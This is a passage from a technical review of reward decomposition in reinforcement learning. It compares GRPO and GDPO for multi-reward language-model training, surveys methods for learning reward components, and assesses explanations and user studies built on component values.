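| 2 and 3 | (0, 1) | 0.577 | −0.577 + 1 = 0.423 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | −1.732 | −0.577 − 1 = −1.577 |

GRPO gives the first three answers the same push because they have the same total. GDPO pushes the first one hardest because only one answer in four was correct, while two had the right format. (The table divides by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divide by one less, which shrinks every figure here by 13% and changes no comparison.)

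Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information. With two answers and two yes-or-no scores, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of ±0.707, although a lead of 2 should affect training more than a lead of 1. GDPO gives ±1.414 for (0, 2). But the information is lost when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, not when it adds the scores. Without the division, the summed scores give ±0.5 for (0, 1) and ±1 for (0, 2).

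Liu and colleagues also count the distinct advantage values that each method can produce, and treat a higher count as a more expressive signal. I don't think this follows if the sum is the true utility. The first three answers in the table are then equally good, and a method that gives them different advantages adds a preference that isn't in the utility. One of the paper's examples is also wrong. Three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all 0. They write that GDPO's would not be, but the two components' advantages are exact opposites, so GDPO's also add up to 0.

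### Weights that move during training

Rearranging GDPO's formula shows what it maximises within a group:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\text{std}(r_k)}\, r_{k,j} - \text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum again, but with a weight of $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$ instead of $w_k$. GRPO divides the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same number, so the division can change how much a prompt counts but not which answer ranks higher. Without any division, splitting the reward would make no difference, as with split updates in a table.

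For a yes-or-no score, the standard deviation depends only on the share of answers that pass. In a group of 16, the extra multiplier is as follows.

| Answers that pass | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.31 |
| 15 | 4.13 |
| 0 or 16 | the score has no effect |

The weights therefore shift as the model improves. Extra weight on rare successes could help early in training, when only one answer in 16 shows a hard skill and an easier score accounts for most of the variation in the total. Extra weight on rare failures is harder to justify. If half the answers are correct and 15 of 16 are short enough, breaking the length limit lowers an answer's total by 4.13 and being wrong lowers it by 2, even though the developer gave both scores the same weight.

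Normalising each score separately also erases differences in scale that the developer chose on purpose. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, by a different group (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), uses GDPO to train a question-answering model that searches for documents. An answer earns up to 1 for its overlap with the correct one. If that score is above 0, the model can earn two bonuses of 0.1 each, one for sending several search queries at each step and one for notes that contain the correct answer. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives a bonus of 0.1 the same effect as a bonus of 1.

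Suppose four answers have overlap scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and only the two half-right answers earn the bonus for queries. Their totals are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages before the batch step are 0.41, 1, 1 and −2.41, so training reinforces the fully correct answer less than the half-right ones. A developer can correct for this by adjusting the weights $w_k$, but the right weights depend on the rewards' standard deviations, which differ from prompt to prompt.

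So if the stated sum is the true utility, GDPO optimizes a different objective. It could still reach a higher total, because a signal that is easier to learn from can more than make up for a slightly wrong objective, as it did for the local rule in Pac-Boy. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens with GDPO.

### Tool calls

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA first trained models to call external programs, using two reward scores. One, from −3 to 3, compared the model's calls with the correct ones, and the other was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. They used 4,000 training examples and four answers per prompt, and averaged the results over five training runs. These figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a public benchmark of tool use.

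| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice the size, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in format. During training, GDPO also reached higher values on both rewards, so its weighted total was higher under any positive weights, including the equal weights GRPO used.

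GRPO without the division (third row) follows the stated sum most closely, and its correctness reward ended up about as high as GDPO's. But it never learned the format, so its total was lower. This is probably because correctness varies over a range six times as wide as format, and with only four answers per prompt, differences in correctness outweighed differences in format. A developer could also fix this by giving format a larger fixed weight, which Liu and colleagues didn't try in this task.

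### Maths and code

The maths experiment trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per prompt. One score was 1 if the answer was correct, and the other was 1 if it was at most 4,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the competitions for these models, with the share of answers over the token limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
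|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Liu and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks, which gives 15 comparisons. GRPO had higher accuracy in four and tied in one. GDPO had fewer answers over the limit in all 15, as we'd expect from a method that punishes rare failures heavily. To compare the methods on the stated sum, we can add accuracy to the share of answers within the limit. GDPO is ahead in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and its average lead over all 15 is about 2.4 points out of a possible 200. Two-thirds of that lead comes from the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps and its longest answers got longer. Liu and colleagues don't mention repeated training runs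 for this experiment, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

That is some evidence that GDPO is an improvement even when the plain sum is the goal. But the table also suggests that the plain sum wasn't really the goal. Both methods made every model less accurate on AIME than before training. The stated utility still rose a lot, because the share of answers within the limit rose by 69 to 85 points, but someone who cares mostly about correct answers would not have accepted the loss of accuracy.

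Changing the weights barely helped. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME moved by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. They then changed the reward so that an answer earned the length score only if it was correct. With this reward, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model and 53.3% for GRPO. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and gave fewer overlong answers on all five benchmarks. On AIME, redefining the reward raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by normalising the original scores separately.

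Liu and colleagues first trained models on programming problems with one score for the share of tests passed and another for length. On four benchmarks, the models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than those trained with GRPO, and kept about as many answers within the length limit. When a third score was added for code that runs without errors, the GDPO models had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on every benchmark, but they no longer passed more tests. The re-weighting may explain this, since each new score that varies within a group influences the advantages as much as each existing score.

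Unlike GRPO, GDPO normalises each score separately and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. A run that kept the plain sum and used only the batch step, with fixed weights to bring the scores to similar scales, would show how much the separate normalisation adds, but the published comparisons don't include one.

### Results from other groups

GDPO did worse in the clearest independent comparison, *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to modify drug-like molecules. The model has to improve the properties that fall short, such as toxicity, and leave the others roughly as they are. Both algorithms were compared on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already learned the task from examples. The success rate is the share of molecules that meet the requirements.

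| How the scores are combined | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Rule that emphasises the worst property | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with all properties on a common scale | 48.9% | 47.0% |

The starting model succeeded 33.7% of the time, so training on a plain average made it worse with either algorithm, and much worse with GDPO. Separate normalisation should be most useful here, because molecular properties have very different ranges. Gao and colleagues blame the averaging, which lets the model over-optimise the easy properties and sacrifice the others. Separate normalisation could make this worse in a group of only four molecules, because it magnifies tiny variations in a property that is already satisfactory.

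This result is weaker evidence about the known-sum case than it seems, because success required every property to be acceptable, so the average was the wrong utility. When the researchers used a rule closer to what they wanted, GDPO and GRPO performed about equally. With a Llama model of the same size, GDPO succeeded more often than GRPO on the familiar tasks (43.4% against 40.3%) and less often on combinations of properties new to the model (35.6% against 37.2%).

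A second ablation, in *STAR-OPD* (Sun, Ma and Yu, 2026), compares two ways of combining scores into one number, so it doesn't test whether keeping them separate helps. Sun and colleagues trained a small model to pick out opinions from product reviews by learning from a larger one. Several scores, such as one for linking each opinion to the right part of the product, determined how strongly each of the small model's outputs counted in training. The full method adds these scores into one number. When they merged the main scores without separate weights, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.747 to 0.734. This result supports choosing the weights carefully.

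### A theorem about separate training

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, claim to prove when applying GRPO to each score separately is nearly as good as applying it to the sum. The paper, from April 2026, concerns models that handle images and call tools. It assumes that

- the training objective is smooth, so its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change;
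- the gradient estimates are correct on average and their variance is bounded, with a bound that grows with the number of scores;
- the number of nested tool calls is limited; and
- every score lies between 0 and 1.

For two scores and $G$ answers per group, the claimed bound on the loss is

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{G}\,\big|\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2)\big| + \frac{\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2}{G}$$

The covariance measures how much the two scores vary together, and $\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$ measures how much the separately normalised advantages differ from the joint ones. So separate training would be nearly optimal when the scores are almost unrelated or the groups are large.

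The proof doesn't establish this, because it multiplies each separate advantage by $\text{std}(r_k)/\text{std}(r)$ before comparing their sum with the joint advantage. That factor undoes the separate normalisation, so the two sides are identical and the difference that the proof bounds is always 0. Real separate training leaves the factor out, which causes the re-weighting. The re-weighting doesn't fade in larger groups either. If we copy each of the four answers in the first example a hundred times, the advantages are still 0.732 and 0.423.

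Adams and colleagues also report simulations in which separate training reached 99.8% of the joint objective when the scores were strongly aligned and 83.1% when they conflicted. Separate training plausibly does better when scores align, since weights matter little when the same answers do well on every score. The numbers are harder to trust because the reported alignment values are impossible under the paper's own definition. The paper defines alignment as the sum of the weighted covariances between scores divided by the variance of the total. That variance contains each covariance twice, so alignment can't exceed 0.5, or 0.25 with two scores, but the paper reports 0.9 in the simulations and 0.71 in a training run with two scores.

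## Can useful components be found when only one reward number is given?

The developers who trained language models on several scores defined those scores themselves. But sometimes the agent receives a single number, and nobody has written down its parts. Most Atari games, for example, show only a running score.

Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same reward. The delivery robot's rewards of −1, −1 and 9 are the sum of delivery and energy, but also of two equal halves, or of the whole reward and a component that is always 0. More generally, for any function $f$ of the state, $r + f$ and $-f$ add up to $r$. A method therefore needs some further criterion for a good split.

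### Components that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, propose that an agent should be able to collect each component without collecting the others, and that no component should be 0 everywhere. Let $\pi_j$ be the best policy for component $j$, and let $U_i^{\pi_j}(s)$ be the value of component $i$ when the agent follows that policy from state $s$. They define

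$$J_{\text{nontrivial}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{independent}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i \ne j} U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

$J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ is how much reward the policies collect from their own components, and $J_{\text{independent}}$ is how much they collect from each other's. Despite its name, $J_{\text{independent}}$ should be small, so the method maximises $J_{\text{nontrivial}} - J_{\text{independent}}$.

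Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors, and either one pays 1 and ends the episode.

| Split | $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ | $J_{\text{independent}}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component per door | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two equal halves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole reward and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each state, a neural network outputs positive shares that add up to 1, and each component is the real reward multiplied by its share. The components therefore always add up to the real reward, but they can't have opposite signs. For example, the method can't split the delivery robot's last reward of 9 into 10 for the parcel and -1 for energy.

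Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks a component at random and follows its policy, with some random actions, until the episode ends.
2. A separate deep Q-network for each component trains on the stored experience, using that component's share of the reward.
3. From a sample of stored states, the agent runs every policy for 10 steps and adds up how much it collects of every component.
4. The splitting network changes its shares to increase the difference between the two quantities.

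Running several policies from the same state requires an environment that researchers can reset to any state, which rules out most real robots. Because the runs are short, two rewards more than 10 steps apart can also look independent even if one policy would collect both.

On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, the method learned one component per corner when it had four components, and divided the grid into halves when it had two. Some runs failed because a component shrank to 0 before its policy had found any reward. In one failed run, all four corners ended up in the same component. Grimm and Singh reduced these failures by giving extra weight to the component whose policy collected the least reward. In each experiment, they also trained four splits and kept the one with the best score.

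Grimm and Singh then tested 2, 3, 5 and 8 components on three Atari games. Nearly every reward went to a single component. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everything to one component), the averages were between 0.94 and 0.995. This is because, if the policies are fixed and the rewards are positive, the two quantities add up to the total reward that all the policies collect, however the rewards are split. The best split then gives each reward entirely to the component whose policy collects it most often. Grimm and Singh prove that this also holds when the policies adapt, as long as their total reward changes little.

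The components mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. We should expect this because the criterion separates rewards by the route they lie on, not by their kind. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it would tend to put the pellets and fruit in one corner into the same component.

Grimm and Singh also let an ordinary deep Q-network choose among the learned policies instead of individual joystick moves. In Seaquest and Assault, its score rose faster than that of a network choosing moves, but levelled off lower. When they changed the games so that only rewards in one part of the screen counted, the network choosing policies still learned faster, and the two reached similar final scores. But training the policies had already taken 10 million steps, so the method reuses earlier learning on a new task, as successor features do, and isn't a faster way to learn the original game.

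### Splitting the distribution of returns

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, found a split without resetting the game. Their agent, DRDRL, extends Rainbow, a deep Q-network that estimates the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. Rainbow spreads its probabilities over 51 returns between −10 and 10. DRDRL gives each component a smaller distribution, with 25 values for two components or 17 for three, and combines them by convolution:

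$$P(Z = v) = \sum_k P(Z_1 = a_k)\, P(Z_2 = v - a_k)$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the component returns, $Z$ is their total, and $a_k$ runs over the possible values of $Z_1$. The formula assumes that the component returns are independent, which is often false. Suppose the delivery return is 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, when the customer is out. The energy return is −4 in heavy traffic, which has probability 0.3, and −3 otherwise.

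| Total return | Independent | Customer is out only in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Average | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Assuming independence gives the wrong probabilities but the right average, and the agent uses only the average to choose actions. Lin and colleagues also built a version that models the dependence. It did much worse, and they suspect the cause is having fewer samples for each estimate.

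Convolution doesn't determine how the total return is split, because adding 1 to every delivery return and subtracting 1 from every energy return leaves the total unchanged. DRDRL therefore adds a second training goal, which is to make the components' best actions lead to different total returns. For each pair of components, it finds the best action for each one and increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of the total return after those two actions. The network also multiplies its state features by a learned code for each component, because otherwise the components would have the same input and be easy to swap.

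DRDRL doesn't calculate component rewards during training, so the researchers worked them out afterwards by subtracting each component's discounted value in the next state from its value in the current state. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. One component accounted for most of the reward near the surface, and the other for most of the reward from shooting sharks. An agent that followed only the shark component soon ran out of oxygen. The components may represent the separate purposes of surfacing and shooting sharks, but they could also represent depth, since the submarine rescues divers at the surface and shoots sharks below it.

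Lin and colleagues compared DRDRL with Rainbow on six Atari games chosen for having several sources of reward. With three runs of 25 million steps per game, DRDRL learned faster. It did clearly worse without the KL term, so making the components differ seems to help learning. It also did worse when each component had 51 possible values instead of 25 or 17. Lin and colleagues take both results as evidence that DRDRL's advantage doesn't come from having smaller distributions to learn, but the second result, if anything, suggests that smaller distributions help.

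### Components that depend on different parts of the state

A year later, the same researchers tried a criterion that doesn't involve policies. In *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), each component should depend on as few state variables as possible, and no component's variables should be a subset of another's. Their example is a game in which the agent gets a reward of 2 for finding a treasure and −2 for bumping into a moving monster.

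| Component 1 | Component 2 | Variables for 1 | Variables for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reward | Half the reward | all | all |
| Whole reward | 0 | all | none |
| Monster and half the treasure | Half the treasure | all | agent, treasure |
| Monster | Treasure | agent, monster | agent, treasure |

Only the last split satisfies the rule. To find such splits, a network learns a mask for each component, which gives each state feature a number between 0 and 1. It then predicts the component's reward from the masked features. Training makes the predicted rewards add up to the real reward and keeps the masks small and different from each other.

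In this game, the network received the coordinates of the three objects and learned only from the total reward. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, the total was 0, and the network predicted components of 1.92 and −1.84. This is the best evidence that a method can recover real components from their sum, because the researchers knew the true components. However, they made the problem easier by supplying the coordinates and asking for exactly two components.

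The rule can also reject a sensible split. The delivery robot gets an energy penalty of 1 at every step of its trip, wherever it is, so the set of state variables that the energy component depends on is empty. The empty set is contained in every other set, so the rule rejects the split into delivery and energy.

On Atari games, the network took images as input. In Up'n Down, jumping on a car gives a reward of 2 and hitting a flag gives 3. The predicted components were 1.98 and 0.03 for one jump, and 0.13 and 2.85 for one flag. The separation was less clean in Gopher, where the predicted components for catching a gopher were 0.21 and 0.61. Each event in these examples has its own reward size, so sorting rewards by size would also have separated the events.

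Lin and colleagues then trained a Q-network for each component with global bootstrapping. It learned slowly at first because the predicted components were still inaccurate, but later learned faster than both Rainbow and DRDRL on their chosen games. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, where one reviewer was sceptical about the size of the gains and the unusual choice of games, but accepted the researchers' reply. The same reviewer also called the method "dynamics-blind", which is a deeper problem because the masks show only which variables affect a component's immediate reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that RD2 learns faster because each component's value also depends on only part of the state, but this doesn't follow from the masks in general, as the example of two machines with a single operator showed.

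### Splits by formula

An agent can also split a reward by a fixed formula, without looking for meaningful parts. Fatemi and Tavakoli use separate channels for positive and negative rewards, and also describe channels based on reward size. In Ms. Pac-Man, a network that predicts rewards for both pellets and valuable fruits may learn the small pellet rewards badly. Here are two ways to split a reward between 0 and 100 into three channels that never exceed 1.

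| Reward | One channel per size range | Channels that fill up in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.44, 0) |
| 50 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.44) |
| Weights | 1, 10, 100 | 1, 9, 90 |

With one channel per size range, each channel receives rewards less often. When the channels fill up in turn, the first one receives something from every reward. In both designs, the last channel's weight is so large that a small error in it can outweigh everything in the others.

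The channels may even be copies of the same reward, each on a different scale. A logarithmic scale magnifies differences between small values, while a linear scale preserves differences between large ones. Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the total across channels converges to the optimal Q-value for a broad class of such scales.

Their experiments cover positive and negative channels, but not size channels or copies. They tested one agent on 55 Atari games with sticky actions, using a scale that is logarithmic for small values and linear for large ones. Its average score was competitive with Rainbow's, although its design is much simpler. It also improved on an earlier agent with a purely logarithmic scale, but that agent had the same two channels, so the improvement came from the scale, not the split.

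Copies can also differ by an added hint, or shaping term. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) gives each copy the full reward plus a shaping term built from a potential, like HARC's grasp reward, so the best policy stays the same. Turning one objective into several this way is called multi-objectivization, as in *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2014).

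This reverses Grimm and Singh's criterion because the copies all have the same best policy, so there is no trade-off between them. But their values differ during learning, which leads to different errors, and combining the copies can cancel some of these.

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the copies by voting. Each copy ranks the actions, and the agent takes the action with the best total rank. Suppose two copies value left above right by 0.1 and 0.2, and a third, with a much larger shaping term, values right above left by 300. The agent would choose right if it added the values, but it chooses left by voting.

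The test used Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The shaping terms encouraged the car to be further right, higher up or faster. All the copies of the learner learned from the same random driving, so the shaping terms could not improve exploration and could only help information about reward spread faster.

Combining the position and height copies worked better than either alone. Adding the speed copy, which was the best by itself, made the ensemble about as good as that copy. An ensemble with five sizes of each shaping term, from 1 to 10,000, did as well as one whose sizes the researchers had tuned in advance. The method therefore saves an engineer from picking the best shaping term and tuning its size, but someone still has to write the terms.

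### Learned and hand-written components

A language model can also write the components, as in Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), where it writes a reward function as a program with several named terms. After an agent is trained, the system reports how each term changed, and the language model uses this to improve the function. The terms have readable names, but their sum doesn't have to match a reward that already existed. The agent learns from that sum, so the separate terms help the designer but not the critic.

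The evidence that people can make sense of learned components is weak. Grimm and Singh mapped where each component gave reward, and Lin and colleagues looked at example games and at which parts of the screen affected each component. Both teams interpreted the components themselves and didn't test whether other people would agree or could use the components to predict the agent's behavior. Researchers who use components to explain agents often avoid this problem by specifying the components in advance, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

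None of these experiments shows that learned components are better than hand-written ones. Lin and colleagues didn't compare DRDRL with the hand-written components of van Seijen and colleagues, because those need preprocessing written for each game. They instead compared their agents with Rainbow, which is no longer a strong baseline, as the Ms. Pac-Man scores showed. The monster and treasure game would have allowed a fair comparison, since its true components are known. But Lin and colleagues report only how accurately RD2 recovered them, not whether an agent learns as fast from the recovered components as from the true ones.

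## Can reward components explain an agent's choices, and do people understand the explanations?

Hand-written reward components have names, such as "delivery" and "energy", so a chart of their values can show a person what the agent expected to gain and lose by a choice. Researchers have built two kinds of explanation from such components. One compares the chosen action with another action, component by component, and the other measures how much the choice would change if a component were removed.

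### Comparing two actions

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. Juozapaitis and colleagues answer with the reward difference explanation (RDX), which lists the differences between the two actions' component values:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

The weights are 1, so the differences in component Q-values add up to the gap between the two total Q-values. A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason against it. The RDX for the delivery robot making its trip instead of staying parked is +8.1 for delivery and −2.71 for energy.

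Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a lorry instead of staying behind it, with these differences:

| Component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +3 |
| Time | +2 |
| Comfort | +0.5 |
| Fuel | −0.5 |
| Crash | −3.2 |
| Total | +1.8 |

Five bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more reward components. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had over ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the critical reasons for and against the agent's choice.

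The critical reasons for the action are the smallest set of positive differences that outweighs all the negative ones together:

$$d = \sum_{\Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i|, \qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i > d$$

The car's disadvantages add up to $d = 3.7$. The goal alone gives 3, which is too little, but the goal and time together give 5, which is enough. A program can find this set by adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$.

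The critical reasons against the action show why the positive set can't be any smaller. Let $v$ be the sum of the positive set without its smallest member. Then

$$v = \sum_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i - \min_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i, \qquad \text{MSX}^- = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{i \in M} -\Delta_i > v$$

Here $v = 5 - 2 = 3$, and the crash difference of 3.2 is larger than that by itself. The explanation is therefore that the car overtakes because of the goal and the time saved, and that it needs both reasons because of the crash risk. The explanation omits comfort and fuel.

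Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black proposed a stricter kind of minimal explanation in 2009. It didn't show the negative reasons, and it assumed the worst possible value for every reason it left out, which made the explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, because the agent's preference depends on those.

### Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built their tool primarily for engineers, who can load a trained agent, step through a recorded game and see the RDX and MSX for any two actions.

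In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues looked at a state near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing contained the components for speed and for distance from the pad. These are shaping rewards, which the game's designers added to guide the agent towards a landing. The rewards for the actual outcomes, 100 points for landing and −100 for crashing, hardly affected this decision or most others. The researchers consider this important because the designer ultimately cares about the landing, and they write that, to their knowledge, no other method could have revealed it.

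The finding is weaker than it sounds because an RDX measures the effect of a single step. It compares the values of two actions, assuming that the agent follows the same policy afterwards, and a competent agent can usually make up for one step without the engine. If skipping one burn raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point, the crash values differ by only about 1 point, even though the penalty is 100. The shaping rewards can therefore decide most individual steps even for an agent that would never choose to crash.

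A second discovery was an error in the agent with local bootstrapping. Some components that can only give penalties, such as the one for high speed, had huge positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, Adam, whose adaptive steps pushed some values slightly above zero early in training. The agent then used those values in its next targets, and the error grew. The error would have been hard to notice from the total alone, because a total can legitimately be positive.

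### How far would the action move?

An RDX needs a second action to compare with, and a robot with continuous actions has infinitely many. MacGlashan and colleagues instead ask how far the agent's action would move if one component disappeared. They call this the component's influence. Ideally it would be

$$I_i^*(s) = \big\| \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \big\|$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the full reward and $\pi^*_{\neg i}$ is the best policy for the reward without component $i$.

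Calculating this would mean training another agent for every component, so they take two shortcuts. First, they keep the values of the current policy and only remove component $i$ from the sum, which gives $Q_{\neg i}$. Second, they don't search for the new best action. They compare the directions in which a small improvement step would move the current action $\bar a$, with and without the component:

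$$I_i(s) = \lambda \big\| \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\| = \lambda\, |w_i|\, \big\| \nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a) \big\|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the step. The second equality holds because $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$. Influence therefore depends on how steeply a component's value changes with the action, so a component whose value is high but does not change with the action has no influence.

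Suppose the delivery robot chooses its speed $a$ and has three reward components, each with weight 1. One is a fee for being on duty, which it receives at any speed.

| Component | Value at speed $a$ | Value at $a = 2$ | Best speed without it | Slope at $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | $20 - 2(a-3)^2$ | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Energy | $-a^2$ | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Fee | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

The total is highest at speed 2. The fee is by far the largest part of the value, but the robot would drive at the same speed without it, so the fee's influence is 0.

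In the example, removing delivery would change the speed by 2 and removing energy by only 1. The second shortcut loses this difference, because the two slopes have the same size and the practical formula therefore gives both components equal influence. Two competing components always get equal influence when the agent has found the best action, because their slopes must cancel there. With more components, none can have more than half of the total influence. Real agents can exceed this limit because their actions are only approximately the best, or because a motor is already at full power. The formula is good at finding components with no effect, but worse at ranking those that conflict.

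MacGlashan and colleagues usually divide each component's influence by the sum over all components. In one run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two moments, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could not get past an obstacle. In the second case, the penalty's greater influence suggested that the robot preferred standing still to risking a fall. In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the influence of the crash penalty started high and fell, while three shaping rewards (position, angle and speed) kept a large influence. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw, although influence also describes one step at a time.

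### Three faults and their repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues used component values to diagnose three problems, but only the third diagnosis relied on influence.

The first was a missing input in Lunar Lander. The researchers compared each component's predicted value with the rewards the agent went on to receive. Most matched well, but the landing component's prediction stayed flat near the end, when it should have changed. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so its network can't predict how soon the reward will come. The researchers added an input that measures how long the lander has been still, and the predictions improved markedly.

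The second fault was the same kind of sign error that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found. Once the agent had learned to land, its predicted value for the crash penalty drifted above and below 0, although the true value can never be positive. The researchers forced the predictions to stay negative, which made them easier to read but didn't change how well the agent landed.

The third was a penalty that discouraged exploration. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks, and it can learn to avoid the penalty by standing still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent predicted almost no forward reward. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the robots made significantly more forward progress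 in the first 200,000 updates. Because the weight ends at 1, the agent finishes with the intended utility. Separating the reward components makes such a schedule easy, because the targets for the separate outputs don't include the weights.

The third case is the most convincing because the repair improved learning. But the test problems were familiar ones that the agent eventually solved without any repairs, and MacGlashan and colleagues didn't compare their engineers with others who lacked the component values. Their claim that the approach needs less computation than trial and error is plausible but untested.

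### Do reward bars help people who don't know AI?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 students at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science students or had taken a course on AI. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer analysis of the same experiment.

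The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Each student first predicted the target and then saw what the agent did, with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation;
- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect each value;
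- reward bars, which show each action's six component values;
- both.

At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about the agent, each worth 25%, with small additions and deductions for other details.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none ($p = 0.005$). Based on the published sums of squares, the difference was about 23 points out of 100. Anderson and colleagues conclude from this result that people needed both explanations for a significant improvement.

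That result doesn't show that reward bars fail to work alone, because with about 31 people per group, a true gain of half a standard deviation would fail to reach significance about half the time. The researchers also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, which doubles the group sizes and keeps saliency maps equally common on both sides. The people with reward bars scored significantly higher ($p = 0.012$), by a little under half a standard deviation. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a smaller and less certain gain ($p = 0.086$). The bars probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show how much they help without the maps.

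Of the 46 students who mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. The bars also showed a flaw in the agent, which predicted large losses from damaging its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never attacked a friend if it had another choice. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values included the shots it would fire at friends by accident while exploring. Eight students, all with reward bars, noticed this "paranoia", but about 54 others saw the same bars and didn't mention it.

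Students who saw reward bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps ($p = 0.007$). The group that saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

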